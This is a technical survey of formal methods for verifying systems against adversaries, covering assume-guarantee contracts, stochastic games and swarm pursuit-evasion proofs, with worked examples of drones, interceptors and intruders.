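Assumption mining can look for the weakest assumption that would make a specification achievable, but *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis* shows that there may be no single weakest one. In the valley with two exits, assuming that the ambusher waits in the north is enough, and so is assuming that he waits in the south, but assuming only that he waits at one of the two exits is not.

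Logical weakness can also mislead, since some assumptions are weaker only because they restrict the system instead of its environment. The paper therefore also requires that forbidding moves to the environment not restrict the system. For safety properties, there is then exactly one smallest set of forbidden moves, and a computer can find it quickly. It consists of the moves after which the system would fail even if the environment cooperated from then on.

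On the patrol grid, the robot loses from 12 states in which the intruder has not yet broken in. The method adds the assumption that the intruder never steps up to a gap that the robot can't reach on the same turn. Under that assumption, the robot wins from all 17 starting states. But this amounts to assuming that the intruder never uses an opening, even though his goal is to use one.

The method makes more sense in hardware design, from which the paper takes one of its examples. A circuit must eventually grant every request, but it may not grant one immediately after a cancel signal, so an environment that sends "cancel" at every step defeats it. It is enough to assume that after each request the environment eventually stops canceling, unless the circuit has already granted the request. The signal does not have to be forbidden completely. An engineer can ask the team building the neighboring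 circuit to satisfy this assumption. A drone that waits for permission by radio has the same problem with a jammer that never switches off, but its designers cannot expect the jammer's operator to cooperate.

The liveness part of a computed assumption, which requires the opponent to eventually make certain moves, is no more credible. An opponent who moved at random would satisfy it with probability 1, but an intelligent opponent could avoid the moves that help the system.

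Assume-admissible synthesis, which Majumdar and colleagues compare with their own method, starts instead from the environment's goals. The system assumes that the environment avoids any strategy that serves those goals less well than another available one. This could work against a scout who wants photographs and a safe trip home, because he has reasons to avoid some moves that would harm the robot. It does not help against an intruder whose only goal is to break in, because his best strategy is the counterstrategy, which the assumption does not exclude.

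A computed assumption is therefore most useful as a list of moves the defenders must prevent. Sometimes a physical limit already rules them out, and sometimes the defenders can do so themselves. For example, the patrol robot has no winning strategy from any state against an intruder who moves two cells per turn, but if the defenders weld one gap shut, the robot can win from 11 of the 25 states.

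## Assume-guarantee contracts between components

So far, we have treated the drone as a single machine that sees its pursuer and reacts. In practice, several companies build its parts, and its owners may replace the radar long before the engine. Contracts let engineers verify each component separately and then calculate what the components guarantee together.

A contract is a pair (*A*, *G*), where *A* is the assumption and *G* is the guarantee. Both are sets of behaviors, and a behavior is a complete record of one possible run, including everything the opponent did. A component whose possible behaviors form the set *M* satisfies the contract if

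*M* ⊆ *G* ∪ ¬*A*

which means that each of its behaviors lies inside *G* or outside *A*. Incer, Badithela and colleagues (2023), in *Pacti*, give an equivalent definition: the component delivers *G* in every environment that keeps to *A*.

Suppose a supplier guarantees that its radar will report an opposing aircraft before it comes within 1,000 m, assuming that the aircraft has a wingspan of at least 1 m and flies no faster than 60 m/s. If a drone with a 40 cm wingspan gets within 300 m unreported, the radar has still satisfied its contract, because that run lies outside the assumptions *A*. *Early Design Exploration of Aerospace Systems Using Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (Rouquette, Pinto and Incer, 2024) compares contracts to datasheets, which also promise performance only under stated conditions.

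### Replacing one component with another

The owners can install a new radar without repeating the proof for the whole drone if the new contract refines the old one. A contract (*A*, *G*) refines (*A*′, *G*′) if

*A*′ ⊆ *A* and *G* ∪ ¬*A* ⊆ *G*′ ∪ ¬*A*′

The new radar must work under every condition the old one did, and perform at least as well under those conditions. A radar that detects aircraft with 50 cm wingspans at 1,200 m meets this requirement, but one that detects aircraft at 1,500 m only if their wingspan is at least 2 m does not, despite its longer range.

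Refinement is particularly useful for learned components, such as a neural network that recognizes aircraft in camera images, because developers retrain them often. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) points out that each retraining invalidates all earlier tests of the complete system. With contracts, engineers only have to check the component that changed.

### A sensor, a tracker and a controller

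Composition calculates the contract of several connected components. Suppose a radar with contract (*A*, *G*) feeds a tracker with contract (*A*′, *G*′). Together they guarantee both *G* and *G*′, but their combined assumption must ensure that the tracker gets what it needs. It consists of *A* and an extra condition *A*″ such that

*A* ∩ *G* ∩ *A*″ ⊆ *A*′

If the radar's guarantee implies everything the tracker assumes, no extra condition is needed, and engineers say that the radar discharges the tracker's assumption. Any part of the tracker's assumption that the radar does not guarantee becomes an assumption of the whole system.

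For the fleeing drone, the contracts might look like this, with *w* for the opponent's top speed in m/s:

| Component | Assumption | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Radar | Opponent has a wingspan of at least 1 m and *w* ≤ 60 | Reports him before he is closer than 1,000 m |
| Tracker | Radar reports arrive, and *w* ≤ 50 | Provides his position within 3 s of the first report |
| Evasion controller | Track starts when he is more than 20 + 60(*w* − 30) metres away; he is alone and gives up within 60 s; the air ahead is open | Drone stays more than 20 m away from him |

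The tracker is software that joins separate radar reports into one path. If the opponent flies too fast, the tracker may wrongly assign successive reports to different aircraft. The distance in the controller's assumption is the head start the drone needs in a straight chase.

The radar discharges the tracker's need for reports. During the 3 s that the tracker needs, the drone may be flying straight toward the pursuer, so the gap can shrink by 3(*w* + 30) metres. What remains is enough for the controller if

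1,000 − 3(*w* + 30) > 20 + 60(*w* − 30)

which is true when *w* is below 42.7 m/s. This speed limit appears in none of the three contracts. A 45 m/s pursuer, whom the drone escaped in the first section, is slow enough for both the radar and the tracker, but he can now catch the drone.

Engineers can also work backward using an operation called the quotient, which takes the contract they want for the whole system and the contracts of the components they have, and returns a contract for the missing component. To escape a 45 m/s pursuer with the same radar and controller, the drone needs a tracker that takes less than 1.07 s. Against a 60 m/s pursuer, no tracker is fast enough, because the drone needs a head start of 1,820 m. With the 3 s tracker, the radar would have to report the pursuer at about 2,090 m.

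### Assumptions that nobody can discharge

The composed contract for the drone still assumes that the opponent has a wingspan of at least 1 m, flies slower than 42.7 m/s, gives up within 60 s and is alone, and that the air ahead is open. The owners can influence the last assumption by choosing where to fly, but the other four are about the opponent.

A buyer can hold a supplier to its contract by testing the radar before paying for it and, after a loss, by looking for the component that failed. *A Compositional Approach to Diagnosing Faults in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) uses contracts for this kind of search. The theory of testing is less complete than the theory of proof. *Some Algebraic Aspects of Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (2023) leaves open whether established methods for testing properties can be soundly extended to contracts.

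No contract binds the opponent. If he flies at 50 m/s, the drone may be lost even though every supplier has met its contract. Composing the contracts can tighten an assumption about him, as it did when the assumed limit on his speed fell from 50 to 42.7 m/s, or show that the system doesn't need the assumption. It can discharge the assumption only if some component restricts what he can do. The welded gap in the patrol robot's fence was such a component, but its own contract would need an assumption about the tools he brings.

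Suppliers also have a reason to add assumptions about the opponent. A radar maker who is unsure about small aircraft can exclude them from the contract, which leaves the risk with the buyer. Vin and colleagues describe a similar arrangement for cars, where the radar maker guarantees accuracy only if the car ahead has a certain width, and the carmaker is responsible for all other cases. An enemy who obtains a military radar's datasheet also learns that an excluded aircraft, such as a drone with a 90 cm wingspan, might get through. Whoever approves the weapon must decide whether to accept these open assumptions. A later section covers this decision.

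### Components that rely on each other

In the chain above, information flows in one direction. A real tracker might also control where the radar points, so that each relies on the other. Proving that each works by assuming that the other does can be sound, despite the apparent circularity, if each component's guarantee at any time step relies only on the other's guarantees at earlier steps.

Suppose time passes in steps and both components start correctly. If the tracker points the radar correctly at one step, the radar guarantees a report at the next. If the radar delivers a report at one step, the tracker guarantees correct pointing at the next. Any failure would require a failure one step earlier, and there was none at the start, so by induction the radar never loses the opponent.

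The argument is invalid without the delay. Suppose the radar's contract guarantees a report at every step in which the tracker points it correctly, and the tracker's contract guarantees correct pointing at every step in which the radar reports. Both can fail at step 10 without violating either contract, because each failure makes the other component's assumption false. Guarantees that something will eventually happen have the same weakness. If two drones each guarantee to share their data eventually only if the other does, both can wait forever.

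*Computation of Feasible Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (Monir, Ait Si and colleagues, 2025) credits Martín Abadi and Leslie Lamport with laying the foundations of assume-guarantee reasoning in the 1990s. Their rules essentially require that the assumptions be safety properties and that each component keep its guarantee for at least one step longer than its assumption holds. Pacti, the open-source program that Incer and colleagues built for calculating with contracts, avoids circular dependencies by not composing two components if each one's assumptions depend on the other's outputs.

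Dardik and Kang (2025), in *Compositional Inductive Invariant Inference via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning*, use induction in the proof of each component. They look for an inductive invariant, a condition that is true at the start, remains true after every step and implies safety. Such a condition can be very complicated for a large system, so they find a simpler one for each component and prove that together these form an invariant of the whole system. They applied the method to a standard protocol that databases use to agree whether to commit or abort a transaction, and to an industrial protocol used at MongoDB, a database company. They say that no existing automatic method could handle the MongoDB protocol, and their own method needed some human help. In the standard protocol, messages may arrive late, out of order or not at all, but no opponent forges them.

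Monir and colleagues' method computes contracts for components that disturb each other. It first calculates the largest disturbance that one component can tolerate while still meeting its requirements. That limit becomes a new requirement for its neighbor, which may in turn lower the disturbance that the neighbor can tolerate. The method alternates between the components until the limits stop changing. If they do, the contracts are compatible, and for two components they contain the largest assumptions of a certain simple shape. The researchers tested the method on linear systems with two or three components and on a simulated electricity network with five units, where the voltage had to be within 45 V of its 450 V target at the 15th time step.

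The method works because each neighbor can accept a tighter requirement. An opponent would not accept one, but the first calculation would still be useful because it gives the largest disturbance that the component can tolerate. The 46.3 m/s limit played much the same role for the drone's straight escape.

### What engineers have verified with contracts

Published examples of contract tools rarely include an opponent. Rouquette and colleagues used Pacti to plan a small spacecraft's visit to an asteroid. They wrote a contract for each step, such as charging the battery or photographing the asteroid, with the spacecraft's condition beforehand as the assumption and its condition afterward as the guarantee. For a 20-step mission, Pacti handled up to 275 constraints on 125 variables. It checked 20,000 combinations of equipment performance and mission requirements in about four minutes and found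 244 that worked.

Incer and colleagues used the quotient to calculate how reliably a self-driving car's vision software must recognize a pedestrian at a crosswalk. It must do so about 96% of the time at the shortest distance in the model, and about 70% of the time at five times that distance. They also used Pacti to steer five robots across a grid without collisions, but one program planned the moves of all five.

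Pacti could not handle conditions that extend over time until Narter, Zhao and Incer (2026), in *Computing GR(1) Assume–Guarantee Contracts*, added support for GR(1), the restricted temporal logic from the previous section. Their example is an emergency-braking system with three components: a supervisor that issues speed commands, the vehicle that carries them out, and software that predicts the distance to an obstacle. Pacti computed the contract for the whole chain, and a separate quotient, in a median of 0.93 s.

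The composed contract included an assumption that none of the components had stated. The supervisor treats the road as clear when the obstacle is more than 15 m away, but the composed contract assumes that the obstacle is at least 20 m away when the road is clear. The obstacle therefore must not be between 15 and 20 m away at any time step, and a car parked 17 m ahead would violate the assumption. At those distances, the supervisor may command a speed below 2 m/s, which the vehicle's contract does not allow while the car is in its moving mode. Engineers could fix this by forbidding the supervisor to issue such commands.

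Narter and colleagues received support from the US Army's ground-vehicle research center, but nothing in their example is hostile. Running time also rises quickly with the number of internal variables that the program must eliminate. In one set of tests, eliminating six yes-or-no variables took 27 s and eliminating eight took more than 10 minutes. The method is sound, but in random tests it found the exact condition in only about 35% of the nontrivial problems of the kind that produce assumptions. In the rest, the condition was stronger than necessary, which for a military system could exclude opponents that the system can handle.

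Vin and colleagues' tool combines proofs with test results, so it can also handle learned components that nobody can fully verify. If tests show that one contract holds in at least 99% of runs and another in at least 98%, both hold in at least 97%, even if their failures are related. In one example, a simulated car measures the distance to the car ahead with a radar, a laser and a camera, and uses the middle of the three readings. The radar's supplier guarantees accuracy only if the car ahead is wide enough, and the laser's supplier only if the air is free of rain and snow. When both conditions hold, the radar and laser readings are accurate, so the middle reading is too, even if the camera's is wrong.

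These conditions held in 35% of the simulated scenes, so the researchers could spend all their testing time on the other 65%. After eight hours of testing, they could guarantee that the car kept its distance in at least 94.59% of runs, compared with 91.55% when they tested the whole system without using the suppliers' guarantees. For a simulated drone flying along a wall in wind, the figures were 99.81% and 99.61%.

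In both examples, a program sampled the scenes from a distribution that the researchers had chosen. An opponent who has read the datasheets can choose to attack only in snow, with an aircraft too small for the radar. The 35% of scenes that the suppliers' guarantees cover would then never occur, and the 94.59% figure would no longer apply.

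## Stochastic games: between the worst case and the average case

Most of the methods described so far let the opponent decide everything the system does not control, including chance events such as a gust of wind or a faulty fuse that makes an interceptor miss. Under these methods, an interceptor that can miss always does, so they cannot guarantee any defense that depends on it. In a stochastic game, chance decides some events with stated probabilities, while the opponent still chooses his own moves.

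In the drone chase, the drone is safe from a 40 m/s pursuer if it notices him more than 620 m away. Suppose its radar reports him at 1,000 m in 95% of encounters and only at 500 m in the rest. A worst-case analysis has to assume the late report, so it finds no safe strategy. If the late reports are random, the drone survives with probability at least 0.95 however the pursuer flies. But if he can cause them by approaching behind a ridge, this bound fails and the worst-case analysis is correct.

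### From pure chance to two players

Suppose some defenders have one interceptor and two places to station it, and an intruder has two routes. The probability of interception depends on both choices:

| | Intruder takes route 1 | Intruder takes route 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Defenders' first option | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Defenders' second option | 0.4 | 0.8 |

The simplest model of such a situation is a Markov chain, a set of states with fixed probabilities of moving from one to another, in which nobody makes any choices. For example, if the defenders always use their first option and the intruder always takes route 1, the defenders intercept him 90% of the time.

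A Markov decision process has one decision maker and represents everyone else's behavior with probabilities. If the intruder takes route 1 on 70% of raids whatever the defenders do, the defenders' first option works with probability 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.72 and their second with probability 0.52, so they choose the first. *Synthesis of Provably Correct Autonomy Protocols for Shared Control* (2019) uses this kind of model to plan surveillance flights near enemy aircraft. The state includes the enemy's positions, but the enemy makes no decisions in the model.

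Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2021), in *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy*, describe two kinds of stochastic game. In a turn-based game, one player moves at a time and the others see the move. If the intruder sees where the interceptor is before he picks a route, he can hold the interceptor's first option to 0.3 and the second to 0.4, so the best fixed choice guarantees 0.4. In a concurrent game, both sides choose at the same moment without knowing each other's choice.

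### Why the defenders should draw lots

In the concurrent game, the defenders can guarantee more than 0.4 by choosing at random. If they use the first option with probability *p*, they intercept the intruder with probability

0.9*p* + 0.4(1 − *p*) = 0.4 + 0.5*p* on route 1, and

0.3*p* + 0.8(1 − *p*) = 0.8 − 0.5*p* on route 2.

A higher *p* helps the defenders on route 1 and hurts them on route 2. At *p* = 0.4, both routes give 0.6, so by choosing the first option 40% of the time, the defenders guarantee 0.6 whichever route the intruder takes. They can't guarantee more, because an intruder who picks a route by tossing a fair coin limits them to 0.6 with either option.

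The intruder may know the 40% figure, and may even have stolen the software that makes the draw, but he must not learn the result. If he does, he takes route 2 whenever the defenders draw the first option and route 1 whenever they draw the second. They then intercept him with probability 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.36, which is worse than not drawing lots at all. A random number generator with a predictable starting value could reveal the result to him.

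The guarantee also covers only the chance of stopping a single raid. If there are ten separate raids, the defenders have about a 0.6% chance of stopping all ten.

### What a probabilistic model checker computes

A model checker is a program that examines every state a model can reach and checks whether a property holds. A probabilistic model checker also works out how likely the property is. Chen, Forejt and colleagues, in *PRISM-games*, introduced one for stochastic games. Its users describe the players, their possible moves and the odds, then ask questions in a logic called rPATL, which adds probabilities and groups of players to temporal logic. For the interceptor, a question might be

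⟨⟨defenders⟩⟩ P≥0.6 [ F intercepted ]

This formula is true if the defenders have a strategy that, whatever the intruder does, eventually intercepts him with a probability of at least 0.6. It is the claim from the first section with a probability added:

∃σ ∀τ ∈ *E* : Pr(φ | σ, τ) ≥ *p*

Users can also ask for the highest *p* that the defenders can guarantee, which is the value of the game, sup_σ inf_τ Pr(φ | σ, τ).

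*Probabilistic Model Checking for Strategic Equilibria-based Decision Making* (2022) explains that PRISM-games first builds the entire game. For most questions it then uses value iteration, which works backward from the end, much like the grid solver for the chase. Suppose the intruder must pass three lines of defense, each with the same four probabilities. The value at the last line is 0.6. An intruder who gets through the middle line must still face the last one, so the 0.9 in the middle line's table becomes 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.96. The other three entries rise in the same way, and the new table has a value of 0.84. Repeating the step for the first line gives a value of 0.936 for all three lines.

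In a turn-based game, the software only has to find the best single move in each state at each step. In a concurrent game, the best choice may be to pick among several moves at random with particular probabilities, and Kwiatkowska and colleagues note that the software has to solve a linear program for every state at every step. The software also returns the strategy that achieves the value.

The 0.936 figure assumes that each interceptor hits or misses independently of the others, which is easy to overlook. If all three have a sensor that fails in heavy rain, they will tend to miss together. A modeler can account for this by making the weather part of the state.

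### Intervals instead of exact odds

Nobody knows that an interceptor hits with a probability of exactly 0.9, so a robust Markov decision process replaces each exact set of probabilities with a range, most simply an interval for each probability. The guarantee then has to hold for the worst probabilities in that range. Researchers picture an extra player, called nature, who picks the probabilities that do the most harm.

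Suppose a drone's next leg has a 70–90% chance of ending in arrival (worth 1), a 5–20% chance of ending in a forced return (worth 0.5) and a 2–10% chance of ending in the drone's loss (worth 0). Nature gives as much probability as it can to the worst outcome, then to the next worst. The result is a 10% chance of loss, 20% of return and 70% of arrival, for an expected value of 0.8.

He and Parker (2026), in *Robust Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Games*, added probability intervals to games in which two players move at once. When the players' aims are directly opposed, nature sides with the opponent, so the calculation treats nature and the opponent as one player. They proved that the value is the same whether nature fixes the probabilities before or after the players choose.

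Intervals can also describe an opponent's habits. If the defenders plan for an intruder who takes route 1 on 70% of raids, their first option promises 0.72 but yields only 0.3 if he takes route 2. An interval makes the promise more cautious:

| Assumed chance of route 1 | Best plan | Guaranteed interception | Result if he takes route 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 70% | First option | 0.72 | 0.30 |
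| 60–80% | First option | 0.66 | 0.30 |
| 50–90% | First option 40% of the time | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0–100% | First option 40% of the time | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Each percentage point by which the opponent may depart from the expected 70% lowers the defenders' guarantee by 0.006. At 20 points, the guarantee falls to 0.6, which they could have had without knowing anything about him. Information about his habits therefore helps here only if it rules out a 50-50 choice.

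Other models let the odds differ from their expected values in only a limited number of states. *Playing Against Fair Adversaries in Stochastic Games with Total Rewards* (2021) assumes a fair opponent, which usually means one who does not forever refuse an option that keeps coming up. Its examples include a surveillance drone flying over a road network. A patient enemy can break the fairness assumption whenever he chooses, as he can the recurring assumptions in reactive synthesis.

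### An opponent who changes his habits

An interval of 60–80% can mean that the intruder has one fixed probability that the defenders haven't measured exactly. It can also describe an intruder who adapts, choosing a new probability within the interval before every raid.

The usual way of solving these models covers both. *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* (2026) describes a common assumption called rectangularity, under which the adversary can pick the worst odds separately for each state and action. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, shows that under this assumption an adversary who changes the odds at every step does no more harm than one who sets them once at their worst. As in the worst-case proofs described earlier, the system gains nothing by trying to learn the adversary's habits.

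Without rectangularity, an adversary can do more harm by changing the odds over time than by keeping them fixed. In one of Grand-Clément's examples, a system moves between two states and earns a point whenever it stays where it is. The adversary controls a single setting with two values, each of which sends the system to a different state regardless of where it is now. By alternating between the values, he makes the system move every time, so it never earns a point. If he had to fix the value for good, or fix the odds of each value, the system would earn a point on at least half of its turns in the long run.

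Rectangularity often makes estimates too pessimistic when the uncertainty comes from the weather. Suppose a drone completes a leg with probability 0.7 in a headwind and 0.9 in a tailwind. In a steady wind, it gets there and back with probability 0.63, because a headwind on one leg is a tailwind on the other. A rectangular model gives each leg a separate interval, which allows a headwind on both legs and lowers the worst-case probability to 0.49. Modelers accept this because the alternatives are hard to compute. Ou and Bi (2024), in *Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty*, give a new proof that the problem is NP-hard without rectangularity, so a fast general method probably does not exist. The pessimism makes more sense against an opponent, who can change his behavior between one leg and the next.

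But an interval limits the probability of each choice given everything the opponent knows when he makes it, and records of his past raids do not measure that probability. The intruder who learned the result of the defenders' draw took route 1 60% of the time, so his records would fit the 60–80% interval even though the interception rate was 0.36 instead of 0.6. The interval would be valid only if he were still at least 60% likely to take route 1 on days when route 2 suited him better.

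He and Parker's method also requires every possible event to keep a probability above zero, whatever probabilities nature chooses. This suits machines better than people, because an interceptor's chance of a hit probably stays above zero, but an intruder can abandon a route completely. It is safer to model the intruder's choice of route as a move in the game and reserve the intervals for events such as hits and sensor readings.

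### Two case studies

Elfar, Wang and Pajic (2019), in *Security-Aware Synthesis Using Delayed-Action Games*, used PRISM-games to plan for a drone whose GPS an attacker can falsify. The drone has to reach a target on an 8 × 8 map and avoid hazard zones. At each step, the attacker can turn it one compass point off course, for example northeast instead of north. A human operator can try to find the drone's true position from the camera feed, and the probability of success depends on its true and estimated positions.

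PRISM-games could not hide the attacker's moves from the drone, so the researchers changed the order of play. The drone first commits to several moves, and the attacker's changes to them follow. This gives him advance knowledge of the drone's plan, which is cautious. For plans of four steps, the model had 11,608 states. For seven steps it had 876,550 and took 232 s to build and 6 s to solve. (Adding more aircraft makes models grow much faster, a problem for the next section.)

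The researchers then combined these short games into a model of the whole mission. With fewer than three position checks, the attacker could always prevent the drone from reaching its target. With three, the drone was guaranteed at least a 33.7% chance of reaching it, and the chance could be as high as 94.4%, depending on what the attacker did. Elfar and colleagues call strategies from such games "inherently conservative" and warn that sometimes no strategy meets the requirements.

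Even the 33.7% figure applies only to an attacker who introduces small errors and doesn't attack on the first step. The model excludes large errors because other software is supposed to detect them, so the figure doesn't cover an attacker who is willing to be detected.

He and Parker tested their method on models from *Automatic Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Systems* (2020). In one, a radio user tries to send messages while a jammer interferes. In a version with 531 states and exact probabilities, the user could guarantee a 0.84 probability of sending the required number of messages. This fell to 0.80 when every uncertain probability could be off by one percentage point either way. In a version with 1,623 states, it fell from 0.77 to 0.71. Small errors accumulate over many steps, so a model whose inputs look accurate to within one percentage point may give an answer that is several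 points too high.

The jamming models took less than 3 s each. The software solved the largest games with directly opposed players, which had more than 2 million states, within two hours on a computer with 16 GB of memory. Using intervals at most roughly doubled the running time. But He and Parker created the intervals by widening existing probabilities by a fixed amount, so the results measure how sensitive the models are, not how well anyone can estimate a real jammer's odds.

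### What counts as chance

The best reason to use these models is that some events are random. A worst-case analysis of the interceptor gives a guarantee of zero, since every shot can miss. It also gives zero for an interceptor that hits twice as often, so it can't help a buyer choose between them. A stochastic game can compare the two, and its guarantee still covers every route the intruder might take.

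It can also show how confident the defenders must be in their intelligence before acting on it. Suppose they are unsure whether the 70% habit is real, and expect the intruder to take route 2 if it isn't. Their first option beats drawing lots only if they are more than about 71% confident in the habit. An official may not be able to state that confidence accurately, but can at least see that the decision depends on it.

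The objection is that the probabilities bring back the behavioral assumptions that worst-case analysis was meant to avoid. This is true of the 70% habit. An intruder who knows that the defenders rely on it can send decoys along route 1 for a month and then send the real attack along route 2, where they have a 30% chance of stopping it. Better records would only make the defenders more confident in their mistake. The 0.6 result avoids this weakness because it does not depend on any assumption about the intruder's route.

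That calculation takes the hit probabilities as given, but they may depend on the intruder's behavior too. Suppose the 0.9 in the interception table came from trials against targets that did not try to evade, and that a determined intruder on route 1 can lower it to 0.2, as evading targets did in the missile simulations described earlier. The second option, which the defenders rejected as a fixed choice, is then better on both routes and guarantees 0.4, while drawing lots in the old proportions, which was supposed to be safer, guarantees only 0.32.

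Engineers can reduce this risk by treating events as random only if the opponent cannot influence them, as with engine failures and turbulence, and treating everything else as his move. His evasive turns then count as moves, along with his routes. This usually lowers the guaranteed probability and makes the model larger. Deciding where the opponent's influence ends also takes some judgment. Radar noise is random, for instance, but he can add to it with a jammer.

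## Verifying engagements between swarms

Nearly all the guarantees so far concern a single opponent, and adding a second can invalidate them. The fleeing drone escapes one 40 m/s pursuer from 1,000 m with 380 m to spare. If two such pursuers start 1,000 m away on opposite sides, they catch it within about 37 s wherever it flies. Each pursuer matches the drone's sideways motion and uses the rest of its speed to close in. The two gaps total 2,000 m at the start and together shrink by at least 52.9 m every second, so one of them reaches 20 m within that time.

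A guarantee against a swarm therefore has to consider the opponents together, and that calculation quickly becomes too large for any computer.

### Why the cost explodes

A grid solver needs a value for every combination of the variables' values. The game between two aircraft with limited turning ability has three variables, so with 100 grid points per variable it needs a million values. In a three-against-three fight, each of the other five aircraft needs three variables relative to the first, which makes 15 variables and 10³⁰ values. A computer that handled a billion values a second would need about 30 trillion years to process them once.

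Researchers call this the curse of dimensionality. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (Ganai, Gao and Herbert, 2024) reports that engineers have used grid methods in practice on systems with at most six variables. With 100 grid points per variable, a computer with 100 times the memory and speed can handle only one more variable.

Planners also have to decide which defender engages which attacker. Three defenders can pair off with three attackers in six ways, and ten defenders can pair off with ten attackers in about 3.6 million ways.

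Even a complete calculation covers only one size of swarm, and defenders rarely know how many attackers will come. Krzysztof Apt and Dexter Kozen proved in 1986 that no general algorithm can check whether a property holds for every size. For any computer program, a designer can describe a family of systems in which *n* members together simulate the program's first *n* steps. A computer can check any one size because it is finite, but an algorithm that could check all sizes could also determine whether the program ever stops, which Alan Turing had shown in 1936 that no algorithm can do for every program. A proof for a particular swarm with simple rules may still exist, but someone has to find an argument that suits it.

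### Splitting the game into smaller ones

A six-variable game needs a trillion values, while two separate three-variable games need 2 million in total, so engineers look for ways to split large games.

Engineers can sometimes split a game into smaller ones and still prove safety. If the drone can always stay at least 20 m from its pursuer horizontally, it is safe whatever happens vertically, so they can solve the horizontal game alone. They may miss escapes that combine a turn with a climb, but they never mark a dangerous state as safe. If the vertical motion affects the horizontal motion, they can treat its effect as a disturbance that the opponent controls, which makes the result more pessimistic but keeps the proof valid.

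Splitting the game by opponent is riskier. Separate calculations for the two pursuers would both show the drone to be safe at 1,000 m, because neither includes the trap they form together. Flying at right angles to the line between them would save the drone only if both started more than about 1,620 m away.

### Matching defenders with attackers

Splitting by opponent works much better for a team that defends a place, because each defender can deal with one attacker and leave the rest to others. Chen, Zhou and Tomlin (2016) use this idea in *Multiplayer Reach-Avoid Games via Pairwise Outcomes*. The attackers try to reach a target on a flat map with obstacles, and the defenders try to catch them or hold them off indefinitely. Finding the best joint strategy is intractable as soon as either team has more than one member, so they solve the game for one attacker and one defender, which needs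 four variables. If all members of each team have the same flight dynamics, one solution covers every possible pair.

Assigning defenders to attackers is then a problem in graph theory. The graph has a line between each defender and every attacker that the defender is certain to stop. The computer finds the largest matching, which is the largest set of lines in which no defender or attacker appears twice. Suppose interceptor A can stop drone 1 or drone 2, interceptors B and C can stop only drone 1, and no interceptor can stop drone 3. The defenders stop two drones if A takes drone 2 and B takes drone 1, but only one if A takes drone 1. Fast algorithms find the largest matching without trying every combination.

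The result is still a proof, because each matched defender has a strategy that beats anything its assigned attacker can do. The defender can ignore the other attackers, so their feints don't weaken the guarantee. The defenders can also recompute the matching during the fight, and may be able to add pairs if attackers fly badly. But the model lets attackers cooperate only through their movements, so it leaves out a drone that jams or rams an interceptor to clear a path for another. It also doesn't count attackers that defenders could stop jointly, which makes the guaranteed number of stopped attackers lower than it could be.

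Chen and colleagues also describe a version that needs less computation because it uses two variables at a time. The defender guards a line across the map and must be at least as fast as the attacker. The defender can stop every attacker that this version counts as stoppable, though it may miss others the defender could also stop. The computation grows in proportion to the number of attackers, while for the four-variable version it grows with the square of the total number of players.

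### Geometry for players that turn instantly

When players can change direction instantly, an engagement can be analyzed with geometry instead of a grid. The best paths are usually straight lines, so the outcome depends on which points each player can reach first. *Multiplayer reach-avoid differential games with simple motions* (Yan, Deng and colleagues, 2023) reviews the results.

Suppose an interceptor flies at 60 m/s, an attacking drone flies at 30 m/s, and they start 900 m apart. If we ignore the capture radius, the drone can reach every point inside a certain circle, called an Apollonius circle, before the interceptor can. The circle has a radius of 600 m, and its center lies 300 m beyond the drone as seen from the interceptor. If the drone's target, a power station, lies outside the circle, the interceptor can always win by flying toward the point of the circle nearest the station and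 updating that point as the drone moves.

Against several interceptors, the drone can safely reach only the points that lie inside all of its circles. In three dimensions, at most three interceptors determine which of those points is nearest the target. To check whether any of ten interceptors can stop a drone, alone or together, a computer therefore needs to check only the 175 groups of up to three, rather than all 1,023 possible groups.

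Unlike matching between individuals, this method also counts captures that defenders make together. *Task Assignment for Multiplayer Reach-Avoid Games in Convex Domains via Analytical Barriers* (2019) simulates five pursuers against six evaders that fly at 70% of the pursuers' speed. The largest matching guarantees three captures by assigning two pursuers to separate evaders and another two jointly to a third, which leaves the fifth pursuer unassigned.

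When pursuers are matched in groups, however, finding the largest matching is NP-hard, so it may take impractically long for large teams. Yan and colleagues describe a faster algorithm that matches single pursuers first, then pairs from those left over, then groups of three. It guarantees at least a third of the maximum possible number of captures. Each capture it finds is still proved, so a poor assignment reduces the number of guaranteed captures but doesn't invalidate any of them.

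These proofs generally give each pursuer only one target. If an interceptor can go on to a second drone, the first can help the second by delaying the interceptor. A drone that flies straight at the interceptor from 900 m away meets it after 10 s. If the drone flies directly away, the interceptor needs 30 s to catch it and ends up 1,800 m from where it started. The first drone is lost either way, but fleeing gives the second 20 s more, enough to fly another 600 m toward the power station. Yan and colleagues report an exact solution for one pursuer and two evaders that includes this kind of sacrifice. They say existing methods cannot handle longer sequences of captures.

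Most of the results also require the pursuers to be at least as fast as the evaders, which would exclude a P1-SUN chasing a Geran-4. They assume that every player knows where all the others are, but Yan and colleagues note that even counting the members of a dense swarm can be difficult. The matching treats each chase as separate, so it does not prevent two interceptors from colliding on the way to different targets.

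### Densities and head counts

A mean-field model represents a swarm by its density, such as drones per square kilometre, and assumes that each drone responds only to that density. Modelling ten thousand drones therefore takes no more equations than modelling a hundred. The equations are exact only for an infinitely large swarm. For finite swarms, the relative error is typically inversely proportional to the square root of the number of drones, so a swarm 100 times larger has about a tenth of the error.

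A result from a mean-field model is a proof about a real swarm only if there is a bound on the model's approximation error, and even then it concerns fractions of the swarm. If 1% of 1,000 drones get through, the density hardly changes, but ten drones reach the power station. The model also leaves out any plan that uses only a few attackers, because five drones out of 1,000 are too few to affect the density. It seems better suited to estimating how many interceptors to buy than to proving that a target is safe.

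Abstraction merges similar situations into one. For example, engineers can divide the airspace into five sectors and record only how many drones are in each. With ten drones, a model that tracks each one has about 9.8 million possible arrangements, while a model that records only the counts has 1,001, which a model checker can easily handle.

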